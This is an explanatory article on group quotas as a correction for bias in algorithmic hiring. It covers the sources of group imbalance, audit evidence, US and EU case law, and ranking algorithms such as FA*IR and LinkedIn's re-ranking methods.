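# Group quotas as a correction for bias in algorithmic hiring, and whether they are lawful

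## How hiring algorithms select people and where group imbalance comes from

A group quota in hiring reserves a fixed number or share of selections for a particular group, such as women or an ethnic minority, regardless of applicants' scores. Quotas are older than hiring software, but they have become an issue for it because algorithms now do so much of the selecting. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Sometimes an algorithm puts forward few people from a protected group, which is a group defined by a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. A quota corrects the numbers directly. Whether it also corrects an unfairness depends on why the algorithm selected so few, and whether an employer may use it depends on the country and on how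 the quota works.

### From job advertisement to shortlist

Hiring begins with sourcing, or gathering applicants. Advertising platforms use software to choose who sees a job advertisement. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) collects several studies in which platforms that optimised for clicks or views showed jobs to audiences that fitted gender and race stereotypes, even when the advertisers had designed neutral campaigns. An employer's later figures don't show this imbalance, because they leave out people who didn't apply because they never saw the advertisement.

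Screening comes next, and it cuts a pool that averages more than 100 candidates per posting to a number that people can handle. Screening tools may use résumés, questionnaires, recorded video interviews or online games. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes how developers typically build a résumé scorer. They give a machine-learning program the résumés of current employees and a measure of each employee's success, such as sales figures. This measure is the "label", which the model learns to predict. The program finds the words that successful employees tend to use and turns them into rules for scoring new applicants. Other systems instead compare each résumé with the job description. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses a ranker of this kind, which converts both texts into long lists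 of numbers and scores the applicant by how similar the lists are.

A score is a number that estimates how well an applicant fits. An employer can select everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, however many that is, or rank the applicants and take the first *k*, which gives a top-*k* list. The number of places on a top-*k* list is fixed, so the cut-off score depends on the competition. This difference matters for quotas because adding one more woman to a top-*k* list always means displacing a man, while a threshold allows another woman to be selected without displacing anyone.

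The top-*k* list is usually a shortlist from which a recruiter or manager makes the final choice. This is only a limited check on the software, because the person choosing sees only the candidates it selected. Fabris and colleagues also note that candidates lower in a ranking risk getting little attention and that recruiters may rely too heavily on the software.

### One hundred applicants for twenty places

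To illustrate the measures of fairness, suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for a job and the employer will shortlist 20 of them. The algorithm sorts applicants into three score bands and treats everyone within a band as equal.

| Score band | Chance of being qualified | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 16 | 4 |
| B | 50% | 32 | 8 |
| C | 25% | 12 | 28 |
| All applicants | | 60 | 40 |
| Expected number qualified | | 31 | 14 |

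These scores are calibrated, meaning that applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified whatever their group, so a woman in band B is as likely to be qualified as a man in band B. The groups still differ in their base rate, the share of applicants who are qualified, which is about 52% for the men and 35% for the women.

Band A has exactly 20 people, so selecting 20 applicants by score alone takes all of them, 16 men and 4 women. The employer can expect 15 of them to be qualified, and no other choice of 20 has a higher expected number. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who are selected, is 26.7% for men and 10% for women.

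Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, which this shortlist does not have. It also fails equal opportunity, which requires equal selection rates among the qualified members of each group, because it is expected to include 12 of the 31 qualified men (39%) but 3 of the 14 qualified women (21%). A score can therefore be calibrated and produce the best possible shortlist while violating both demographic parity and equal opportunity. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) finds that such conflicts generally arise in a hiring model of this kind.

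The United States also uses the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that flags a group's selection rate if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 37.5% of the men's, less than half the 80% threshold. A flag is a reason to look closer, but it does not settle whether the employer broke the law.

### Three sources of imbalance

The low number of women in band A could have any of three causes, or a mixture of them, and the selection rates alone are not enough to tell which apply.

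Label bias is error in the training data that understates one group's qualifications. Supervisors' performance reviews can contain this error. Fabris and colleagues report evidence that stereotypes about competence can depress supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. If an employer trains its model on such reviews, the model will mark down applicants who resemble those employees. It will also pass the usual accuracy test because, as Brookings points out, correctly predicting a biased review counts as a correct prediction.

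The best-known case is an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon trained on a decade of its own résumé data. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that the tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women colleges. Most accounts attribute this to biased hiring records. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) suggest in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that the model may instead have lacked some job-relevant information that correlated with sex, and used sex as a stand-in for it. The two faults are hard to tell apart from outside the model.

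Isley and colleagues also measured how label bias affects a top-*k* list, using university admissions, which have the same structure as hiring. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme, each scored by admissions officers from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then added an average of *b* points to each man's score and subtracted an average of *b* points from each woman's, trained a model on the altered scores, and had it admit the top 20%. As *b* rose from 0 to 2.5, the share of women among those admitted fell to almost zero. The true quality of the admitted class also fell, because weaker men displaced stronger women, so label bias harms the employer as well as the applicants.

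The invented pool has no label bias because its bands are assumed to reflect real qualification. An actual employer cannot be sure of this, because it can check calibration only against its own records. If those records understate women's qualifications, the check will not reveal the bias.

The second source is a real difference in qualifications that earlier inequality produced. Fabris and colleagues describe how men and women, and different ethnic groups, end up in different industries and at different levels of seniority, and how women lose working years to caring for others. An employer that wants a department head with ten years of management experience may well find fewer women who have it, and an accurate score will reflect that. This can be hard to distinguish from label bias. Someone who missed out on years of management may lack skills she would have learned in them. But a two-year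 gap on a résumé often counts against an applicant whether or not it makes her worse at the job, which is a flaw in the measure.

Lastly, the model may predict less accurately for one group. Brookings gives the extreme example of a model that is always right about 95% of the population and always wrong about the other 5%, yet is still 95% accurate overall. A more realistic example is speech recognition, which some employers use to transcribe and analyse interviews. The AI Incident Database's account of *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, Sheard's study of hiring systems used by Australian employers, gives one vendor's word error rates as under 10% for English speakers in the United States and 12 to 22% for non-native speakers with accents from other countries. In a complaint against the software company Intuit and its interview vendor HireVue, the ACLU (2025), a civil-liberties organisation,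 alleges that an automated interview was unlikely to recognise the speech of a Deaf Indigenous applicant accurately.

When measurement error is purely random, the group measured less accurately can be over-represented or under-represented among those selected, depending on how the employer uses the scores. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) shows that this group is over-represented when an employer selects fewer than half of the applicants on raw scores, because random error moves more of its members to the extremes, including the top of the ranking. If the employer instead allows for the noise by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average, fewer of the group reach the top, and *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) reports that it is then under-represented. Transcription errors are probably not random in this sense, since a garbled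 answer is more likely to look worse than better.

Accuracy does not always differ between groups. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) tested a screening model on held-out applicants, including more than 31,000 women, and found it equally good at ranking men and women. Equal accuracy does not rule out label bias, because a model can predict a biased label equally well for both sexes.

### Why deleting the protected characteristic does not help much

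Hiding sex or race from the algorithm does not correct an imbalance that comes from a real difference in qualifications. The algorithm in the invented example can put 16 men and 4 women in band A without any information about sex.

Leaving gender out of the data does not correct label bias, because the rest of the application still reveals gender. When Isley and colleagues left it out, a simple model could still predict it from the text with an AUC of 99.6%. This means that, given a random man and a random woman, the model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After they obscured names, pronouns, titles and other gendered words, the AUC fell to 81.2%, still far above chance.

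Their algebra shows why this matters. Take one application in a male version and a female version, otherwise the same. If the error in the labels depends only on sex, a well-fitted model will score the male version higher by

baseline + 2*b* × Δ,

where the baseline is the gap that the model would show with correct labels, *b* is again the points added for men and taken from women, and Δ is how much the switch from female to male raises the probability, judged from the text, that the applicant is a man. They estimated Δ at 0.912 and the baseline at −0.67, a slight tilt towards women. With *b* at 1, the male version would gain about 1.2 points, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. Only if Δ fell to zero would this bias have no way into the score.

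Large language models can also infer a candidate's background from small clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés written for Singapore, with no names and identical except for languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering. The models identified ethnicity and gender with high accuracy, and they favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men.

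Models that can infer a person's background do not necessarily act on it, though. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept the language field constant across 620 résumés, and nine models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time. Yet any common effect on the suitability scores was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. When the researchers forced models to choose between two résumés, they found a large disparity, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, but it disappeared once they allowed ties. Tan and colleagues' shortlist measure is similarly sensitive because it counts a résumé one point below the best as a loss. One point may keep someone off the shortlist in a crowded ranking, so their result matters, but it does not show large differences in how the models rate people. The direction of the differences also varies. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*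 (2026) found that models picked women more often than men among equally qualified candidates, by margins that depended on the model and the job.

Hidden clues probably do the most harm when a model is trained on biased labels, because using the clues helps it predict those labels. A general-purpose model that hasn't been trained on an employer's past decisions is less likely to use them.

### Four million applications through one vendor

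Most of this evidence comes from constructed tests, but Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of real screening from pymetrics, a vendor whose applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. About 42% of applications did not lead to a recommendation, and a human reader probably never looked at those any further.

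Pooling results across jobs can hide imbalance within them. Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, which is well within the four-fifths rule. The vendor's earlier analysis had pooled the data in the same way and found nothing to flag, but US guidelines call for a separate analysis of each job. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance, which can look even-handed on average.

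The researchers therefore tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap was statistically significant. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications, and those with adverse impact on Asian applicants received 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the highest group's rate in those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Gaps between the sexes were much rarer. Fewer than 2% of positions had adverse impact on women, so the ratio of 0.375 in the invented example is far from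 typical of this vendor.

The study also found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected by the models for all four. If the decisions were independent, that figure would be about 3% at the average rejection rate. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, though there were only 522 such people. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, total rejection was no more common than chance would predict, which suggests that the shared vendor caused the excess in this study. A group quota would help only some of the people rejected everywhere, because they need not be concentrated in any protected group.

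Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact. A larger gap is that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. The data therefore fit several explanations for the adverse impact. The employees an employer picked as examples of success may have been a skewed group, the applicant groups may have differed in traits the job needed, or the games may have measured some people badly.

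## What counts as a quota, and how the number is set

An employer that wants more women on its shortlist can use several methods, and people call most of them quotas. The methods differ in what they set and in whether they can change the decision about a particular applicant. Suppose the pool of 100 includes Daniel, in band A, and Maria, in band B. An employer selecting by score alone would take Daniel and reject Maria. The table shows which methods could reverse that result, assuming a lottery decides between applicants of the same sex in the same band.

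| Device | Version for the 20 places | Could it take Maria and reject Daniel? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | Exactly 8 women and 12 men | Yes |
| Minimum share | At least 8 women | Yes |
| Target with a timetable | Aim for 8 women per shortlist within three years | Not by itself |
| Tie-break preference | Women first within a band | No, their bands differ |
| Shortlist inclusion rule | At least 1 woman | No, band A already supplies 4 |
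| Separate cut-offs | Women need band B, men need band A | Yes, if more people pass than there are places |
| Ranking within each group | The top fifth of each sex | Yes |

### How the devices differ

Under the fixed quota, the employer takes the 4 women in band A and 4 of the 8 in band B, and 4 of the 16 men in band A lose their places. The minimum share gives the same list here. The results would differ if 10 women reached the shortlist on their scores, because the minimum share would change nothing and the fixed quota would cut the number of women to 8. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) describes a minimum share that the US Supreme Court upheld in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). At least half of a plant's new trainees had to be Black until the proportion of Black workers in its skilled jobs roughly matched the proportion in the local labour force.

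A target is a number that an employer aims for but need not change any individual decision to reach. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency*, a 1987 Supreme Court case, a public agency aimed to fill 3 of 55 expected openings with women. The agency also took sex into account when it filled one promotion, and the man who missed out sued. He would not have lost the job because of the target alone, but the target gave the agency a reason to apply a preference, and he could have lost the job because of that preference.

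The effect of a tie-break preference depends on what counts as a tie. With 20 places, the preference changes nothing in the invented pool, because band A has exactly 20 people. With 10 places, the employer would take all 4 women in band A and 6 of the men, compared with an average of 2 women under a lottery. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) suggests treating two candidates as equal if their scores differ by no more than, say, 0.05. If ties are defined broadly enough, the preference can have more effect than a quota. For example, if the employer merged bands A and B and preferred women within them, it would fill the 20 places with 12 women and 8 men.

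The best-known shortlist inclusion rule is the Rooney Rule of the National Football League (NFL) in the United States. When it was introduced in 2003, it required teams to interview at least one minority candidate before hiring a head coach. According to the NFL's *The Rooney Rule*, teams must now interview at least two external candidates who are people of colour or women when filling a job as head coach, general manager or coordinator. Teams make the final choice and can interview as many other candidates as they like, so the rule takes no interview away from anyone. If the shortlist had a fixed length, the rule would reserve a minimum share of it for women and people of colour.

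Separate cut-offs set the standard each group must meet, so the number of people who pass can vary. A quota sets the number instead. If women need band B and men need band A, 12 women and 16 men pass, which is 8 people too many. Bent's example of separate cut-offs is an employer that interviews white applicants with a school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75.

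Ranking people only against their own group can give the same result as a fixed quota, even though it does not seem to involve a number. In the invented pool, taking the top fifth of each sex gives 12 men and 8 women, as the fixed quota does. The US Department of Labor ranked people this way on the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test that many employers used in the 1980s. A raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile of white test-takers and a Black candidate at the 83rd percentile of Black test-takers, and the department referred people to employers by percentile. Congress banned the practice for employment tests in 1991.

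### Outreach, interviews and job offers

A quota on outreach reserves some recruiting effort for a group. Men who would have applied anyway still can, and lose only the advantage of having fewer rivals. A quota on a fixed-length shortlist takes a chance at the job from someone who would otherwise have made the list. If 20 people are shortlisted for one job, that chance is 5% on average, and probably less for someone who only just made the list. A quota on job offers takes the job from someone who would otherwise have had it. A quota on dismissals is harsher still, because someone loses a job they already hold. Bent singles out strict equal-rate rules for dismissals as a likely legal problem, and notes that the man in *Johnson* kept his job and could seek other promotions.

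Measures applied early in the hiring process deprive people of less, but they may also achieve less. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2023), in *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints*, describe how Facebook gave its recruiters an extra point for each hire who added to diversity. The managers who made the final choice had no such incentive, and many of the candidates the recruiters found got no offer. The recruiters went back to their old methods.

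This can happen even if the managers are unbiased. Parasurama and Ipeirotis model an algorithm that must shortlist equal numbers of men and women, and an unbiased manager who then hires one person. The men and women are equally good, but fewer women apply. If the manager's judgement matches the algorithm's exactly, the manager hires whoever the algorithm ranked first. That person would have been shortlisted anyway, so the parity rule changes nothing. The more the two judgements differ, the better the chances of the women whom the rule added. In simulations based on 799,000 applicants to eight technology firms, the rule modestly raised the average share of women among hires, but for some jobs it had no effect.

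*'I don't want to be the Rooney'* (Rhim, Kahler and Reid, 2026), which draws on conversations with more than 20 coaches, reports a related complaint that the Rooney Rule is rigged against them. The NFL reported in 2026 that Florida's attorney general had criticized the rule from the other side, calling it "blatant race and sex discrimination", and that the league had no plans to drop it.

### Equal selection rates as a hidden quota

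An employer can require its algorithm to select men and women at equal rates without writing down a number. Critics call this a hidden quota, and when the number of places is fixed, equal rates do determine how many places each group gets. If 60 men and 40 women apply for 20 places, the algorithm must select 20% of each group, which is 12 men and 8 women. In general, a group that supplies *n* of the *N* applicants must get *k* × *n*/*N* of the *k* places.

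Whether the constraint overrides anyone's score depends on how the scores are distributed. If men and women were spread across the bands in the same proportions, selection by score would produce roughly equal rates and the constraint would have little effect. But base rates differ in the invented pool, so the employer can equalise the selection rates only by passing over men in band A for women in band B. Weerts and colleagues make the general point that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, such a constraint has to treat people with similar chances of being qualified differently, which results in a "hidden" quota.

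The lawyer Stewart Baker makes a more political version of the argument in *Stealth Quotas*, an article on the US law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He mainly criticises a privacy bill that would have made companies mitigate any "disparate impact" of their algorithms. Baker argues that developers cannot look inside a machine-learning model and separate the legitimate causes of a disparity from the illegitimate ones, so they can only train it on data altered to portray a "fair" world or penalise it for results with the wrong demographics. The model then learns to pick the best people within each group. Because the vendor does this before selling the product, the employer and the rejected applicants may never find out.

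Baker compares this to training a promotion model to favour engineers who are good at softball, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congress is Preparing to Restore Quotas in College Admissions*. The model would pick the best engineers who could still win the softball tournament, and it could just as easily pick the best ones who would fill a demographic quota. The drafters of a later version of the bill backed down in 2024, and Baker celebrated the "rout" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth Quotas Bite the Dust*.

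Baker is right that a vendor could hide a quota in this way. But the claim that developers can't separate the causes is too strong. Isley and colleagues, for example, estimated how many points an application would gain just from reading like a man's. The amendment Baker proposes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth quotas take a big step back in Congress* would allow group-based adjustments to remedy proven discrimination that had affected the data, so it assumes that people can sometimes identify such effects. Baker also takes equal treatment of groups to mean selecting them in proportion to their share of society, whereas a constraint on selection rates only compares groups of applicants.

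Bent defends constraints with some tolerance, arguing that a rule that keeps selection rates within an interval resembles the hiring targets in *Weber* and *Johnson*, and that it bars nobody because it is only one component of the algorithm. Bent is more cautious about a strict equal-rate rule, which might need a time limit. Bent imagines an employer that tries a neutral selection method, checks the results against the four-fifths rule, and moves on to the next-best method if they fail. A constrained algorithm arguably does the same thing very quickly. Bent admits that this analogy could prompt comparisons with quotas.

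In practice, a tolerance may leave an algorithm little choice over how many women to select. Under the four-fifths rule, selecting 6 women and 14 men would fail, with selection rates of 15% and 23.3%, while selecting 7 women and 13 men would pass, with rates of 17.5% and 21.7%. An algorithm that maximises the expected number of qualified people will therefore select exactly 7 women. The tolerance lowers the quota of 8 to a minimum of 7, so 3 men lose their places instead of 4. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that even with a tolerance, the most accurate way to meet the constraint is to use a separate cut-off for each group.

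Some changes to the training data are a better answer. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim disputes the assumption that taking race into account when building a model is always affirmative action. One of Kim's examples, which Weerts and colleagues discuss, is giving a minority group more weight in the training data, which can make the model more accurate for that group without making it less accurate for anyone else. Similarly, a developer who corrects mistaken labels can accept whatever selection rates result, but one who keeps altering the data until the rates are equal has chosen the number in advance.

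### A model that never sees sex when it scores

Lipton and colleagues examine a model that is hard for either side to classify. The developer uses group membership during training to bring the selection rates together, but the finished model scores people without it. They simulated 2,000 people in a job market where employers had hired on experience alone. Men averaged about 11 years of experience and women about 5. Women also tended to have longer hair, which was irrelevant to the job. The trained model almost equalised the hiring rates by scoring long-haired people higher. As a result, several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and several long-haired men gained jobs.

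The same pattern appeared in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after a quarter of the admitted women were relabelled as rejected to simulate bias. Among the applicants set aside for testing, the constraint changed 43 from admitted to rejected, 5 of them women.

Baker's account fits the totals well, since the developer has trained the model towards a chosen ratio and the buyer may not know this. It fits the individual decisions less well, because no man loses a place because he is recorded as male, and some women lose places because their other data resemble men's. How far this departs from an open quota depends on how much those other data reveal about gender. They revealed little in this admissions example, where the AUC was 0.59. Lipton and colleagues show that if the data reveal gender completely, the model can reproduce separate cut-offs for men and women exactly.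 The text of an application can reveal gender almost completely, as it did in Isley and colleagues' data.

Such a model still isn't strictly a quota, because nothing checks how many women are on each shortlist, and the rates can diverge when new applicants differ from the training data. But it is closer to a quota than to a target, because it changes individual decisions.

### Choosing the benchmark

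An employer sets the number by choosing a benchmark, a group of people whose make-up the selections should match. Parasurama and Ipeirotis point out that there is no agreed benchmark. LinkedIn's ranking system used qualified candidates, while one study used everyone who worked on an online labour market. The table applies five benchmarks to the 20 places. The labour-force and population figures are invented.

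| Benchmark | Women's share | Women shortlisted | Expected number qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score alone) | – | 4 | 15 |
| Local workers trained for the job (invented) | 25% | 5 | 14.75 |
| Qualified applicants | 31% | 6 | 14.5 |
| All applicants | 40% | 8 | 14 |
| Whole local labour force (invented) | 45% | 9 | 13.75 |
| Population (invented) | 50% | 10 | 13.5 |

Applicants are easy to count, but if a platform showed the advertisement mostly to men, a quota based on the applicant pool reproduces that imbalance. Weak applications from a group also raise its quota. If 20 more women with no relevant experience applied, women would be half the pool and would get 10 places.

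Basing the quota on qualified applicants avoids that problem, but the employer has to estimate who is qualified from its own records. If those records understate women's qualifications, this label bias also lowers the quota meant to correct it. Suppose the records show 14 qualified women when there are really 20. Women would then make up 39% of the qualified applicants and should get 8 places, but the employer would calculate 6.

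A labour-force figure comes from outside the employer's own hiring process, so its advertising and scores can't distort it directly. But it can be hard to decide which workers to count. The whole labour force makes sense for a job that the employer teaches from scratch, but not for one that requires a particular degree. Weerts and colleagues describe a case, *Badeck*, in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted minimum percentages for women based on their share of the graduates and students in each discipline. A population benchmark doesn't account for training, so a single employer would have to make up for differences that began in school or in people's choice of career.

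Sometimes the benchmark describes the workforce an employer eventually wants, and the employer must also decide how fast to get there. The agency in *Johnson* wanted its workforce to match the area's labour force in the long run, but its short-term goal was only 3 women in 55 openings. The plan in *Weber* reserved half the training places. Suppose a department of 100 people has 10 women, aims for 25, and replaces 20 people a year, with men and women equally likely to leave. If a quarter of the new hires are women, the department will have about 15 women after two years. If half are, it will have about 24, and it will pass 25 in the third year unless the employer ends the quota.

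## Algorithms that enforce a quota on a ranked list

An employer that has set a quota, such as 8 women in a list of 20, still needs an algorithm to produce a list that meets it. Most methods rearrange the scoring model's output, while others change the model itself. Score bands and partial orders keep small, uncertain differences in score from deciding who gets a place, without setting a quota.

### Filling the reserved places first

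The simplest algorithm uses each applicant's score and group. It ranks women and men separately, takes the top 8 women, and fills the other 12 places with the highest scorers who remain, whatever their sex. In the invented pool, this produces the same list as the fixed quota, with 12 men from band A, 4 women from band A, and 4 women from band B. If a lottery decides within each band, a man in band A has a 75% chance of a place and a woman in band B has a 50% chance. The expected number of qualified people on this list is 14, the most possible for any list with at least 8 women.

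The order of the steps affects how many women get places. If the employer filled the 12 open places first, a lottery among the 20 people in band A would give women about 2.4 of them on average. The 8 reserved places would then go to 8 more women, for a total of about 10. The employer therefore has to decide whether women who would have got a place anyway count towards the 8.

Ranking each group separately makes sense if scores are reliable within a group but not between groups, an assumption known as the group model of bias. If an evaluator marks every woman down by 10%, for example, the best woman still ranks first among the women, even if weaker men outscore her. Desai, Gupta and Salem (2023), in *Using Algorithms to Tame Discrimination*, object that bias rarely affects everyone in a group equally, and that the model discards sound comparisons between groups along with unsound ones.

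This algorithm chooses 20 people but doesn't rank them. If the employer sorts them by score, the 4 women from band B will be in places 17 to 20. A recruiter who reads only the first 10 names will see 2.5 women on average, or 25% instead of 40%.

### FA\*IR: a test at every place

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm for ranked lists whose readers stop partway down. It checks the first place, then the first two places, and so on to the end of the list. The paper's examples come from XING, a job platform that serves mostly German-speaking countries. A search for economists returned one woman followed by nine men, although women made up 27% of the top 40. A search for copywriters had the same proportions, but the only woman in the top 10 was in seventh place.

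The employer chooses a target share *p* and a significance level α. FA\*IR does not insist on the full share in every prefix, because a fair process would sometimes fall short by luck. It compares the list with one built by tossing a weighted coin for each place, where the coin picks a woman with probability *p*. If the first *i* places contain *x* women, the probability that the coin would have picked *x* or fewer is

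F(x; i, p) = Σ C(i, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁱ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to x,

where C(i, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* places out of *i*. The prefix fails if this probability is α or less.

With a target of 0.4, the probability of no women in the first 4 places is 0.6⁴, or 13%. For the first 5 places it is 7.8%. At a significance level of 0.1, the list therefore needs a woman by place 5. Repeating the calculation for each place gives these minimums for a list of 20:

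| Minimum number of women | Required from place (uncorrected) | Required from place (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 18 | – |

The score-only list fails the uncorrected test because it has 4 women in 20 places, and the coin would produce 4 or fewer only about 5% of the time.

The correction is necessary because a list of 20 is tested 20 times, once for each prefix, and each test can fail by chance. Without the correction, a list built by flipping the coin would fail at least one test about 18% of the time, although the employer chose a 10% failure rate. FA\*IR therefore applies a stricter significance level to each prefix, so that the failure rate for the whole list is α. The usual formula for independent tests would overcorrect because the prefixes overlap, so Zehlike and her co-authors calculate the failure rate directly.

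Their original procedure could not always find a suitable level for short lists, because the minimums are whole numbers and the failure rate changes in jumps. Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo solved this in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (2020) by searching the possible tables of minimums for the one whose failure rate is closest to α. For 20 places and a target of 0.4, the best table has a failure rate of 9.8% and requires only 4 women. The score-only list can then pass if its 4 women rank high enough.

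FA\*IR builds a list by sorting the protected group and everyone else into two queues. If the table requires another woman at the next place, it takes the best remaining woman. Otherwise it takes the best remaining person from either queue, and a tie goes to the protected group. In the invented pool, the 4 women in band A take the first 4 places and men from band A take places 5 to 17. Under the uncorrected table, place 18 goes to a woman from band B, and the final list has 5 women and 15 men. Under the corrected table, FA\*IR selects the same 20 people as the score alone and changes only their order.

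A target share of 0.4 is therefore much weaker than a quota of 40%, because it sets the point at which a shortage of women becomes hard to explain by chance. An employer that wanted FA\*IR to guarantee 8 women in 20 places would have to enter a target of about 0.52, even without the correction.

If each group has at least *k* applicants, FA\*IR guarantees that every prefix passes and that people in the same group stay in score order. It must sometimes leave out someone who outscores a person on the list. Zehlike and colleagues prove that no other list meeting the same conditions makes the largest such score gap smaller.

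But FA\*IR can't detect whether the scores are biased. Its designers expect the employer to know already that the original ranking rests on inappropriate grounds. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of these methods, says the underlying assumption is that differences in scores between groups come from the groups' different circumstances. In the invented pool, for example, the uncorrected test requires a fifth woman even though the scores are accurate.

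### LinkedIn's minimums and maximums

The re-ranking algorithms that LinkedIn published in 2019 (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*) start with a target share for each group and make no allowance for chance. The number of people from a group in the first *i* places must equal the group's share of *i*, rounded down or up. If the target for women is 40%, there must be exactly 2 women in the first 5 places, 4 in the first 10 and 8 in the first 20. The company preferred this to a significance test partly because it is easier to explain. A recruiter who knows the proportion of women among the people matching a search will see about the same proportion at the top of the results.

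The simplest of the four algorithms is greedy: it fills each place in turn without looking ahead. If any groups are about to fall below their minimum, it takes the highest scorer from those groups. Otherwise it takes the highest scorer from any group still below its maximum. In the invented pool, all 4 women from band A appear in the first 10 places, and women from band B take places 13, 15, 18 and 20. The list has 12 men and 8 women, the same as when reserved places are filled first, but the women are spread through it.

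With more groups, the greedy algorithm can leave a group below its minimum when several groups need the same place. Two of the other algorithms try to prevent this by looking ahead. Suppose three groups have targets of 55%, 30% and 15%, and hold 5, 3 and 1 of the first 9 places. Place 10 could go to the 55% group or the 15% group without breaking a rule. But the 55% group will need another place by place 11, while the 15% group can wait until place 14, so the look-ahead algorithms choose from the 55% group. The fourth algorithm adds people when a minimum requires them, then moves high scorers up the list as far as the other minimums allow.

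Geyik and colleagues prove that the greedy and look-ahead algorithms always meet the minimums for up to three groups. With four or more, the greedy algorithm can fail. The fourth algorithm works for any number of groups, provided each has enough candidates. The researchers also ran simulations with 2 to 10 groups, using a million ranking tasks for each number of groups. The greedy algorithm did best at keeping high scorers near the top, but it missed more minimums as the number of groups grew. The look-ahead algorithms missed none, although nobody has proved that they never will with four or more groups. LinkedIn chose the greedy algorithm for its recruiter search, where it balanced only gender.

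FA\*IR and LinkedIn's algorithms both work on the output of an existing model, which makes them easy to add to a hiring system. *FairSearch* (2019) packages FA\*IR as a tool for this purpose. Re-ranking can also come after any other filters. For example, LinkedIn may remove candidates who work at the recruiter's own company, which could upset a balance the model had achieved.

A hiring panel may have several rankings rather than one set of scores. Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Aggregation*, give an algorithm that merges them into a top-*k* list with a minimum and maximum for each group. For every possible placement of a candidate, it adds up the distances between that place and the candidate's rank on each interviewer's list. If three interviewers rank someone first, third and eighth, the total for putting that person second is 1 + 1 + 6 = 8. The algorithm then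 finds the list with the lowest overall total that meets the quotas.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finds the best such list, and that its running time stays manageable as the number of candidates grows. If an employer merged the rankings first and then repaired the quota, the result would be guaranteed only to have an objective value within three times the minimum. For a full ranking of every candidate, their method guarantees a value within twice the minimum. The method requires each candidate to belong to exactly one group.

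### Separate cut-offs and constrained models

An employer can also enforce a quota by giving each group its own cut-off score. To fill 12 places with men and 8 with women, it uses the scores of the 12th-ranked man and the 8th-ranked woman. In the invented pool, the cut-offs are band A for men and band B for women, with a lottery at each because too many people qualify. An employer can instead set cut-offs from past applicants and apply them to new ones as they arrive, but this doesn't guarantee an exact number from each group, because new applicants may differ from past ones. In either case, the employer needs to know each applicant's group when it decides.

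Lipton and colleagues, who proved that separate cut-offs are the most accurate way to meet a constraint on selection rates, also describe how to find them. They start with the decisions the model would make without a constraint. They then calculate how much reversing each decision would narrow the gap between groups per unit of accuracy lost, and make the reversals with the highest ratio first. In the invented pool, replacing a man from band A with a woman from band B lowers the expected number of qualified people by 0.25 and narrows the gap in selection rates by about 4.2 percentage points. The gap starts at 16.7 points, so four replacements close it.

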